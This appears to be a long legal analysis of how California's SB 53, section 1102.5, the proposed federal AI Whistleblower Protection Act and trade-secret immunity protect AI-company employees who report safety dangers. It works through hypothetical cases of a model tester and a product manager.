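
### Section 1102.5 and trade secret information

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They may report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate or correct the violation. The section does not protect a report about a danger that involves no violation of law.

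SB 53 expanded what this older protection covers in AI by turning several safety practices into legal duties. LawAI lists violations that any employee can now report, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

Subdivision (g) limits this protection. It exempts company rules that implement the confidentiality of "trade secret information", as well as "actions by employers against employees who violate" that confidentiality. The same exemptions apply to lawyer-client and physician-patient privilege.

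Read broadly, the exception lets an employer punish anyone who discloses a trade secret, even in a report to the Attorney General about a real crime. *Whistleblower Protections*, a California Chamber of Commerce guide for employers, summarises the exception as exempting action against employees who violate "these rules". The statute is narrower because it refers to employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. An employee who sends an embarrassing memo to an agency may break the company's confidentiality rule without revealing a trade secret.

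A narrow reading of the exception would require the employer to show that the material was a trade secret and that it punished the employee for disclosing that secret, not for making the accusation. Disclosing the one-in-three figure would probably still be protected, since it is doubtful that the figure is a trade secret. An employee could go further and argue that a confidential report to an agency never violates confidentiality, because the information stays secret from competitors and the public.

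This last argument has a weakness. Section 1102.5 already leaves disclosure to the press unprotected, so if confidential reports to agencies could never violate a trade secret's confidentiality, the exception would cover very little. It would apply mainly to reports inside the company, where an employee might give a secret to an investigator who was not supposed to see it. The comparison with lawyer-client privilege also favours employers, because a lawyer normally may not reveal a client's secrets, even to an official.

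The case of the former beer worker offers employees limited help. According to Seyfarth Shaw, the court refused to declare confidentiality agreements unenforceable as a matter of public policy because doing so would let former employees disclose trade secrets. The court acknowledged that California protects employees who report reasonable suspicions of illegal activity to a government agency, but held that this protection did not extend to information given to attorneys for a class action. Protection therefore depends partly on who receives the information, but the ruling does not establish that a report to an agency may include a trade secret.

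The most defensible reading, which lies between the two, is that subdivision (g) can probably apply to a report to the Attorney General, but only for material that meets the legal definition of a trade secret and only if the employer acted because of that material. An employee outside the covered group should not assume that a court would be more generous.

Two clauses in SB 53 connect it to the older section 1102.5. Under one of them, section 1107.1(b), a frontier developer may not sign a contract that would stop covered employees from making the disclosures that section 1102.5 protects. This helps a covered employee who wants to report some other crime, such as fraud against investors, because section 1102.5 bans restrictive rules and policies but does not mention contracts. The clause covers entering into a contract but not enforcing an existing one. Since it protects only what section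 1102.5 protects, it probably also carries over that section's trade-secret exception. A covered employee may therefore have more freedom to disclose a trade secret when reporting a weapons danger than when reporting fraud.

Section 1107.1(j) provides that the new section does not "impair or limit the applicability" of section 1102.5, and it specifically mentions the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53. Preserving section 1102.5 does not extend its exceptions to section 1107.1. The exception in section 1102.5(g) begins "This section does not apply", so it limits only section 1102.5. An employer's argument that section 1107.1(j) preserves this exception for every report, including one by a covered employee, would therefore be weak.

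### Two colleagues, one file

Suppose the tester has a colleague, a product manager, who plans the model's release and is not responsible for assessing its risks. Both received the same file at work. It contains the one-in-three figure, a description of the test, a message showing that managers knew of the result, and a page on a new training method that is clearly a trade secret. Each sends the whole file to California's Attorney General. The table assumes that both have reasonable cause for what they believe.

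| Situation | Tester (covered) | Product manager (not covered) |
|---|---|---|
| The release is dangerous but breaks no law | SB 53 protects the score, description and message; the training page is doubtful | Neither section protects the report |
| The company published a false statement about the test | SB 53 protects the same three items, and section 1102.5 may also apply; the training page is still doubtful | Section 1102.5 protects items that are not trade secrets; the company may be able to punish disclosure of the training page |
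| The company sues for breach of the nondisclosure agreement | SB 53 should defeat the claim for protected items | Section 1102.5 does not mention contracts, so the claim has a better chance |
| The company sues over the trade secret | No express immunity in either section | No express immunity in either section |

The first row shows the largest difference between them. The product manager has the same evidence of a possible mass-casualty weapon, but he cannot use section 1102.5 because he has no violation to report, so the trade-secret exception never becomes relevant. Luskin notes that California courts also recognise claims for dismissals that violate public policy, which might help him, but that rule is much less specific. It might be safer for him to take the matter to the tester, who can report it herself if she reasonably believes it.

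Both could improve their position by removing the training page, which an official does not need in order to understand the result. Whether the company may lawfully dismiss the product manager could depend on that one page.

Even an employee who wins faces uncertain remedies. SB 53 allows court orders and attorney's fees, but Luskin points out that it does not specify back pay or compensation. Section 1102.5 allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. LawAI considers this far too small to deter a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

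### How the Legislature narrowed the bill

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it would have protected nearly all workers who came into contact with AI development, including contractors, advisers and board members.

The first versions of SB 53 kept much of this breadth. The March 2025 text counted contractors, certain unpaid advisers and corporate officers as employees. It banned restrictive rules and policies but did not mention contracts. The bill's sponsors told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies used nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements so broad that they often limited nearly every disclosure the law did not expressly protect. The committee had received no opposition at that point.

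By July the bill banned restrictive contracts as well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a version that protected all employees of a large developer and barred developers from preventing outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' staff, from giving information to the Attorney General. An evaluator such as METR might have benefited from this clause if it was providing services to the developer.

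Amendments between 2 and 5 September limited the main protection to covered employees, excluding contractors. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that auditors and "red-teamers", people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection if they worked for third parties. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might still persuade a court that they are legally an employee.

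After July, the threshold for catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, which broadened the definition. But the harm now had to arise from a single incident, whereas the July text had also allowed a "scheme, or course of conduct".

In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to requiring developers to publish documents and send risk summaries to the state. They argued that developers should not have to disclose trade secrets at all, even with permission to redact them. They opposed the whistleblower provisions on different grounds, arguing that existing law was already robust and that the bill rewrote it for just one industry. If the Legislature had agreed and dropped the new section, every AI employee in California would have had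 to rely on section 1102.5 and its trade-secret exception.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He said that protecting too many people would make unfair use of the protections more likely, and that the sponsors took the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

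This account suggests that the Legislature responded to the trade-secret objection by limiting who could report, not what a covered employee could disclose. That would support reading section 1107.1(a) as protecting disclosures of technical detail, because the Legislature would have had less reason to restrict the group on these grounds if disclosures of trade secrets were already unprotected. But the evidence is thin. Gandhi was not a legislator, and Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. The Senate Rules Committee released letters about the bill but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

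### Reports about redacted documents

SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have allowed the Attorney General to request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, although the Attorney General might still obtain the text in an investigation or lawsuit. An employee may be the first to tell the state what a developer has redacted.

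Suppose a company reports that its model gave testers no significant help with weapons, then blacks out the next sentence, which says that the model gave usable advice in a third of trials once the testers had defeated its safeguards. The published sentence might be true of ordinary use but misleading without the hidden one. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and nobody can apply that test properly without the hidden sentence.

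The tester could send the sentence to the Attorney General under section 1107.1(a), because the sentence itself discloses the violation. The product manager would have to use section 1102.5, and the company would probably cite the redaction as proof that he revealed a trade secret. But blacking out a sentence does not make it a trade secret. If the company had told the public that it removed the sentence for public safety, a later claim that the sentence was a trade secret would also look less convincing.

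The redaction may itself be unlawful, because a developer can remove only what is necessary for one of the permitted reasons. An employee could report that the developer had hidden an embarrassing result without such a reason, and the proof would again be the redacted text.

The five-year rule gives either employee a way to reduce the risk. Instead of copying the document, the employee could tell the Attorney General which passage is misleading and ask the office to obtain the full version from the company. Describing the passage might still reveal part of a secret, but much less than handing over the file would. The office's request would, however, alert the company to the report.

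### Federal law and federal contracts

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply, according to the Public Press. An executive order does not by itself repeal a state statute, so SB 53 would lose its force only through a court ruling or an act of Congress. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

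Partial preemption would affect the two groups of employees differently. If a court struck down only the duties to publish documents and report incidents, SB 53's severability clause should keep the rest in force, so covered employees could still report catastrophic dangers. But the product manager would lose most of his current AI-specific grounds for reporting under section 1102.5.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. In July 2025 the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a federal contract barred staff from sharing certain test results outside the project, the developer could argue that SB 53 no longer protected staff who reported those results to California's Attorney General. Whether it protected staff who reported them to a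 federal authority would depend on whom the contract allowed to see the results.

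## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect paid workers in any job, including product managers and testers, at almost any employer. It would cover reports of some dangers even when no law has been broken. Unlike California's section 1102.5, it has no trade-secret exception. But it would protect only a "lawful act", and an employer could argue that disclosing a trade secret is unlawful.

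### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 3460 the same day, with the same operative wording as the Senate bill. Each bill went to a committee, and neither appears to have left it by early December 2026. In July 2026 a tracking site listed no hearing or other committee work on the Senate bill. Another tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, listed only one of the Senate committee's 23 members among the cosponsors. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

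In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislative database, records that on 23 July senators withdrew the motion to take up the bill.

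### The operative sentence

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employer may not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone because of "any lawful act" done "in providing information regarding" an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. They must reasonably believe that the conduct they report is a vulnerability or a violation, but they are protected even if they are mistaken.

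The bill defines an *AI security vulnerability* as a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Technology counts as emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to the state of the art at the time.

An *AI violation* is either any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A breach of SB 53 alone does not meet the first definition, because SB 53 is state law. The second definition would cover the weapons example even if the release were legal, since the company knew the test result and decided to go ahead. It also has no minimum number of deaths, so a risk to 49 people, which SB 53 would apparently exclude, could qualify.

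The words "failure to appropriately respond" make an employee's case harder to prove. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), call the wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. The employee's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

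It also means an employee may need more confidential material. If the company adds a filter before release and says that it has dealt with the danger, the tester's original score is no longer enough to rebut that claim. She would want the results of tests with the filter on, and perhaps the messages in which managers discussed whether it worked.

The bill protects reports to the "appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports inside the company to a supervisor or to someone the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. People who assist an official investigation are protected too. Like SB 53, the bill does not include the press or private evaluators among the listed recipients.

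The bill less clearly covers reports to state authorities. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 corporate fraud law with a very similar whistleblower clause, refers to a "Federal" regulatory or law enforcement agency. The AI bill leaves out "Federal", which suggests that a report to California's Attorney General could qualify. Gitau and colleagues still recommend naming state regulators and attorneys general in the bill.

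### "Information regarding" and "lawful act"

The bill does not mention trade secrets, confidential information or documents. Whether it protects the tester when she sends her file therefore depends on how a court reads "information regarding" and "lawful".

The federal bill's phrase "information regarding" favours her. SB 53 requires the information itself to disclose the danger, but the federal bill requires only that it concern the danger and the company's response to it. The score, the description and the managers' message all meet this test, and so would the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Even the page on the training method might qualify if the method helps explain why the model gives weapons advice. "Providing information" also naturally includes handing over a document that contains it.

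The word "lawful" could remove much of this protection. A court might read it to exclude only crimes, such as breaking into a colleague's account to obtain the file. It might also exclude disclosures that violate a trade-secret statute, even where the violation is purely civil. On the strictest reading, it would exclude any disclosure that breaches a contract. Nearly all the evidence discussed so far would then be excluded, because the tester's nondisclosure agreement covers almost everything she learned at work.

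The contract reading is the weakest of these, because an employer could use a broadly drafted agreement to decide in advance which reports to regulators the Act protects. The trade-secret reading is stronger, because a person who discloses a trade secret without permission may well break a statute. Disclosures covered by the separate federal immunity should count as lawful, but where that immunity does not apply, the employer has a serious argument that the disclosure was unlawful.

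Under that argument, the tester could lose both a trade secret suit and her protection against dismissal. Suppose she sends the whole file to a federal agency, and the company dismisses her and sues over the training page. If the court finds that she unlawfully disclosed a trade secret, the company can argue that sending the page was not a "lawful act" and that the Act therefore did not prohibit dismissing her for it.

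She could best answer that the company dismissed her because of the score and the message, which she could lawfully send. The bill adopts the burden of proof from a federal aviation whistleblower law, so she needs only to show that protected reporting contributed to the dismissal. The company then bears the same burden as under SB 53. It would meet that burden much more easily if she had included a page that the agency did not need.

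Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same phrase, "any lawful act", and its history gives some support to both sides. A 2002 Senate Judiciary Committee report said the phrase would not protect illegal actions, such as the improper public disclosure of trade secrets. Because that example is limited to public disclosure, it leaves room for a confidential report to a regulator. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia held that the law did not allow employees to steal documents or break contracts. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board was more receptive in *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), where an employee had given confidential company documents to the Internal Revenue Service. The board did not treat his breach of company policy as decisive, and sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had transferred the documents lawfully. An employee who gives an agency a few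 relevant documents in confidence can cite *Vannoy*, but one who copies a whole project folder would probably face the objection in *Jennings*.

Narrow readings have defeated many Sarbanes-Oxley claims before. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who wrote that law's whistleblower provision, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. That dispute was about who could bring a claim, not what "lawful" meant, but it shows how long employees may wait for Congress to correct an ambiguous word.

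### The waiver clause

The bill's last clause provides that its rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered by any contract", policy or condition of employment. An employee therefore cannot sign away the right to sue for retaliation, and a company cannot require arbitration before she seeks relief. If the Labor Department has not decided her complaint within 180 days, she can take it to federal court and ask for a jury.

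The clause does not expressly void nondisclosure agreements, but Gitau and colleagues read it as barring an employer from enforcing one against someone who has made a protected disclosure. Their reading is persuasive on one point. If breaching the agreement made a disclosure unlawful, the agreement would in effect alter the employee's rights under the Act, which the clause forbids. This is probably the best argument against the contract reading of "lawful".

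The clause would less clearly defeat a lawsuit for breach of the agreement. The bill creates a right not to suffer discrimination during or after employment, and a company that sues for breach is not claiming that the tester waived that right. She would again have to argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, though the bill's wording helps her because it forbids an employer to "threaten" or "harass" and covers former employees. SB 53 is clearer for the employees it covers because it expressly forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected disclosure.

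Nor does the waiver clause deal with trade-secret claims that rest on a statute instead of a contract.

### Reporting a security flaw

The protection for reports of security vulnerabilities is in some ways the broadest in the bill. It covers any flaw that "could potentially" allow someone to acquire the technology, and the employee does not have to show that anyone broke a law, that the company failed to respond or that the public is in danger.

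An engineer might find that an outside supplier's account can download the weights of the company's newest model. A useful report must identify the account, the server and the missing control. Until the company repairs the flaw, anyone who obtains the report could use it to steal the model. Unlike the tester, who can leave out the training page, the engineer cannot make the report safe by removing the technical detail, because the detail and the concern are almost the same thing.

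The company might also claim that the description is a trade secret, since a rival willing to steal the weights could obtain economic value from it. A court might refuse to count value that depends on theft, but the US definition of a trade secret does not expressly exclude such value.

The word "lawful" sets a more definite limit on how the engineer may prove the flaw. Downloading the weights to show that it can be done would be the theft that the report is meant to prevent, and the company could reasonably argue that it was unlawful. A written description with an access log would usually be enough for an investigator. Reporting first to a supervisor or the security team also makes sense, because the bill protects internal reports equally, the company can fix the flaw, and no outsider learns of it in the meantime.

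The definition also excludes a flaw that exposes the weights of a model no longer close to the state of the art. An engineer may therefore have to disclose an unreleased model's evaluation scores to show that it qualifies, even though a report about a supplier's account would not otherwise need them.

### Supporters, employers and proposed amendments

In the bill's announcement, carried by Capitol Releases, Grassley said that too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. In a letter of 10 June 2025, more than 20 public interest organisations urged Congress to pass the bill. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, says the organisations cited retaliation and nondisclosure agreements.

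Sayidali and colleagues support the bill mainly because it covers dangers that are not yet illegal. They note that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. Federal protection for private-sector workers generally depends on the type of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues also say the defence-bill amendment would extend protection to contractors, although the original bill already covers independent contractors.

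The word "lawful" partly answers the developers' objection that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets, because it gives an employer a defence against someone who uses a safety report as cover for taking valuable code. But it does not distinguish a leak to a competitor from a confidential report to a regulator.

Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments on 15 July 2026. Several would widen the bill's coverage, for example by removing the "failure to appropriately respond" wording and including violations of state AI laws. Another would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That amendment is aimed at researchers at outside evaluators, who often test a model without being the developer's employees or contractors. To be protected, they would still have to send their concerns to a recipient on the list.

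AIWI's other amendments would strengthen the bill's protections against retaliation. The bill already offers reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. AIWI would specify that back pay includes equity, because self-reported figures suggest that equity makes up 44 to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic. It would also add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, criminal penalties for individuals, court orders during the case, and protection for workers on visas. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. That could help an employee who reports a danger and is then accused of breaching the company's document policy.

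One amendment would forbid employers to impede or discourage protected activity, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement that people could reasonably understand to restrict that activity. It is modeled on Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which bars companies from impeding communications with the agency. The change would matter most to employees who stay silent because they believe their agreement forbids reporting. The bill currently gives them no provision they can invoke until after they report.

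The amendment would not resolve the trade-secret question, however. It covers only "protected activity under this Act", which the Act would still limit to lawful acts. If disclosing a trade secret is unlawful, an agreement that forbids it does not impede anything the Act protects. None of AIWI's proposals defines "lawful" or grants immunity from a trade-secret claim. The Act would address the problem more directly if it stated that a confidential report to a listed recipient is a lawful act even if it contains a trade secret.

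AIWI also proposes to protect public disclosure if the employee has reported through another channel and seen no adequate action within a reasonable time. Employees could go public without reporting first if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. This resembles the fourth right-to-warn principle, with clearer conditions. The proposal excludes classified information but does not mention trade secrets. If Congress added public disclosure to the existing list of protected acts, the word "lawful" would presumably apply to it too, and an employer would have a much stronger objection to the publication of a trade secret than to a confidential report.

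### Rival federal drafts

Obernolte, who sponsored the House version of the bill, later produced a narrower text with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. This discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. Its whistleblower section copies much of the earlier bill but changes what an employee may report.

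| Point | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Covered if the company fails to respond appropriately | Covered, if at all, only by reference to a law for federal employees |
| Security flaw that could allow theft | Covered | Covered only if it involves a violation of federal law |
| Act must be "lawful" | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on waiving rights by contract | Yes | Yes, in nearly identical words |
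| Trade secrets in an employee's report | No clause | No clause |

The first row refers to the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects government employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The draft protects "any other lawful disclosure" under that law. A court might read this as giving private employees the same right, or might decide that it adds nothing for people the older law does not cover. The older law also generally excludes disclosures that another law specifically prohibits, which would give employers a second place to raise a trade-secret argument.

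The draft has more detailed rules for company documents. Developers could redact trade secrets from the public versions of their safety frameworks, while the director of a federal AI standards centre could see unredacted audit reports on request. The draft also exempts audit material from public-records requests. None of these rules covers what an employee submits, so the draft leaves open how trade secrets should reach the government through whistleblowers.

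The draft's effect on California law could matter more to the tester than its whistleblower section. The draft would preempt some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. States could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but could still enforce laws of general application. A developer could argue that this ends SB 53's protection for covered employees, at least for reports about a model before release, because that protection applies only to frontier developers. Section 1102.5 covers all industries and would survive, together with its trade-secret exception. If the developer's argument succeeded, the tester would lose the only provision whose wording favours technical detail and gain a federal right limited to lawful acts.

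Other proposals could also affect whistleblowers. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a stand-alone House bill of July 2026 takes audits and transparency reports from the draft. Each new federal duty like these would add to the violations that an employee could report under either whistleblower text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic has circulated a bill that would also override some state laws, though the company has said it will rewrite that wording. For employees in California, much depends on whether the final wording of any such override spares SB 53's whistleblower section.

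## Trade-secret liability when the danger breaks no law

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret claims, but only if they are reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. SB 53 and the federal bill also cover dangers that may violate no law, but neither gives immunity from a trade-secret claim. Someone who reports such a danger and includes a trade secret could therefore keep her job and still lose a trade-secret lawsuit.

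### The conditions of the immunity

The immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) protects an individual from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" for certain disclosures. Any individual can use it, including the tester, the product manager and staff at an outside evaluator.

The recipient must be an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. California's Attorney General and officials at federal agencies qualify. A member of Congress very probably does too, since the statute does not limit "official" to the executive branch. Managers and colleagues do not qualify, although SB 53 and the bill both protect internal reports. Their exclusion rarely matters, because a company has little basis to complain that its own safety manager learned its secret unless it had deliberately kept the secret from that manager. METR and the press do not qualify either.

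The individual must make the disclosure "in confidence", a condition that neither SB 53 nor the bill imposes. A report sent only to the Attorney General's hotline should meet it, but a copy sent to a journalist would not.

The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The violation can be of state law, and the suspicion need not prove correct. Before 2016, the statute covered reports only to a government body with authority over the violation. Congress dropped the authority requirement, so a whistleblower no longer loses protection by choosing the wrong agency. It kept the words "suspected violation of law".

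In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio read the word "solely" generously, which matters because few people act from a single motive. Michael Pircio worked for a consultancy that provided audit services to FirstEnergy, an energy company. After a political scandal implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he allegedly downloaded 57 confidential files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court dismissed the trade-secret claims against him, holding that impure motives would not matter if he had disclosed the files no more widely than the statute allows.

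Section 1833(b)(5) does not excuse acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), a report on the bill, also stresses that the immunity covers disclosure but not unlawful access. FirstEnergy argued that Pircio had exceeded his permissions to obtain the files. The court said this was not "improper means" under trade-secret law, because otherwise a whistleblower could be immune for handing over a file but liable for obtaining it.

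The court read the clause as preserving claims under other laws, such as the federal anti-hacking statute. The claim under that statute failed too, because the regional appeals court applies it to hackers and not to employees who misuse files they can open. Three months later, the US Supreme Court also read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A tester who copies a file she is allowed to open therefore faces much less risk under the statute than one who uses a colleague's password.

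Pircio's case is encouraging for whistleblowers, but other courts need not follow a trial court's ruling. He also won unusually early, because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter from his lawyer showing where the files went. Employees usually have to prove such facts later. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a 2016 case that the Ohio court distinguished, an employee carried boxes of documents out of an insurance company. The judge let the company's claims proceed because nothing yet showed whether he was a whistleblower or had given his lawyer everything he took. In a 2018 California case, the court could not yet tell whether an employee had complained to a state agency in confidence. A tester should therefore mark her report confidential and keep a record of what she sent and to whom.

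### Protected from dismissal but open to a lawsuit

The table assumes a confidential report to a government official that includes a trade secret relevant to the concern.

| What the person reports | Protection from dismissal | Immunity from a trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: a violation of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Probably, for covered employees | Yes |
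| SB 53: a catastrophic danger, with no suspected violation | Probably, for covered employees | No |
| Federal bill: a violation of federal law | Yes, if the bill passes | Yes |
| Federal bill: a failure to respond to a danger, with no other suspected violation | Uncertain, even if the bill passes | Doubtful |
| Section 1102.5: a violation reported by the product manager | Doubtful, because of the trade-secret exception | Yes |

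The clearest gap is in the second row, where SB 53 bars the company from dismissing the tester for her report but the company can still bring a trade-secret claim against her. In the fourth row she could lose both protections, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and a disclosure without immunity may be unlawful. The company cannot win a trade-secret claim against the product manager, but it may be able to dismiss him.

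The gap also affects legal advice, because the purpose condition applies to disclosures to an attorney. If the tester shows a lawyer the file and asks whether the release breaks the law, she is investigating a suspected violation and the immunity should apply. If she already believes the release is legal and only wants help reporting the danger, the immunity may not apply. Advice that the release is legal could also hurt her if she later writes to the agency, because it would be harder for her to say that she suspected a violation at that point.

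The tester would have more protection in court. One clause lets employees use a trade secret in a retaliation lawsuit, but only if they were punished for reporting a suspected violation of law. A broader clause gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in any document filed under seal in a lawsuit, whatever its purpose. She could therefore file the material under seal with immunity, even though she had none when she sent it to the Attorney General.

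The remaining risk is mainly civil. Sprankling warns that an AI whistleblower not covered by an exception could face criminal liability, but the main federal offence requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. The person must also intend or know that the owner will be harmed. A tester who sends a file to a regulator to prevent an attack would not ordinarily intend such an economic benefit.

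Damages might also be modest. The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a court can award the owner's actual loss and the defendant's unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the agency keeps the file secret, the company has lost little and the tester has gained nothing. A court can add up to twice the compensatory damages for wilful and malicious misappropriation, but not in a federal claim against an employee whose employer failed to give the required notice of the immunity. Still, the tester would have to pay for her defence, and the prospect of that expense may keep her silent.

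### Finding a violation of law in SB 53

Sprankling wrote that because no comprehensive law regulated AI, it was unclear whether a whistleblower could reasonably believe that a developer had broken the law. He did not discuss SB 53, under which employees of large developers could suspect several kinds of violation.

The most useful violation to report is a breach of the company's own safety framework. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards and reviews test results when it decides whether to release a model. If the framework promises to hold back any model that gives usable weapons advice until the safeguards work, the tester's file would be evidence of a suspected violation as well as a danger, and the immunity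 should cover it.

A false statement could serve the same purpose. If the company tells the public that its safeguards reliably block weapons advice, the one-in-three figure is evidence that it has broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee might also suspect that the company failed to report an incident. SB 53 requires a report to the state within 15 days, and also disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

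This is the strongest way to close the gap, because both halves of the argument rest on statutory text. The main weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. If a company promises only to "consider" test results before release, its employees have little basis for suspecting that it broke that promise. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, though the ban on false statements does apply to them. SB 53 sets penalties only for large developers, but that should not affect the immunity, which requires a suspected violation, whether or not it carries a penalty.

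Before release, a company may also have said nothing about the model, so there would be no statement to call false. And a company could publish an honest account of an alarming result, follow a permissive framework and release the model without breaking SB 53. The Legislature's findings say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the Legislature did not make due care a legal duty. A covered employee could still report the danger, but would have no immunity for disclosing any trade secret in the report.

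If a report describes both a danger and a suspected violation, a court may again have to decide whether the tester disclosed the material "solely" to report the violation. The reasoning in *FirstEnergy* favours her, since her wish to prevent harm would not make the disclosure any wider. A stricter court might examine each document separately. The test score and the managers' message would help prove that the company broke its framework, while a page on how terrorists might use the advice would prove only the danger. The tester should name the provision she suspects the company of violating and explain how each document bears on it. Pircio's lawyer took similar care, and the court noted that the lawyer's letter tracked the statute's language. But the tester must actually suspect a violation, and citing a provision only for protection would invite a challenge.

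SB 53 could also help people who report under the federal bill, such as the engineer who found that a supplier's account could download model weights. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased weights. If the flaw breaches that framework, the engineer can report a suspected violation of California law to a federal agency and rely on the immunity.

### Whether an "AI violation" is a violation of law

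The federal bill seems to offer a simpler solution, because its definition of "AI violation" includes a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. If the bill became law, the tester could argue that Congress had classified the failure as a violation, and that reporting it therefore meets the condition in section 1833(b).

The argument is weak. The definition begins with the words "In this Act", and the U.S. Senate text prohibits only retaliation. It does not require developers to respond to dangers, penalize them for failing to do so, or give an agency power to make them respond. A company that ignored the tester's warning but did not retaliate against her would have committed an "AI violation" without breaching any duty in the bill.

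The structure of the definition also supports this conclusion. It lists failures to respond separately from violations of federal law, which would be unnecessary if such a failure were already a violation. The tester could reply that courts should read whistleblower protections generously, and that Congress would not have invited people to report dangers while leaving them exposed to lawsuits. That is sensible as policy, but the bill does not amend section 1833(b), and a judge would probably hesitate to treat a definition as an amendment.

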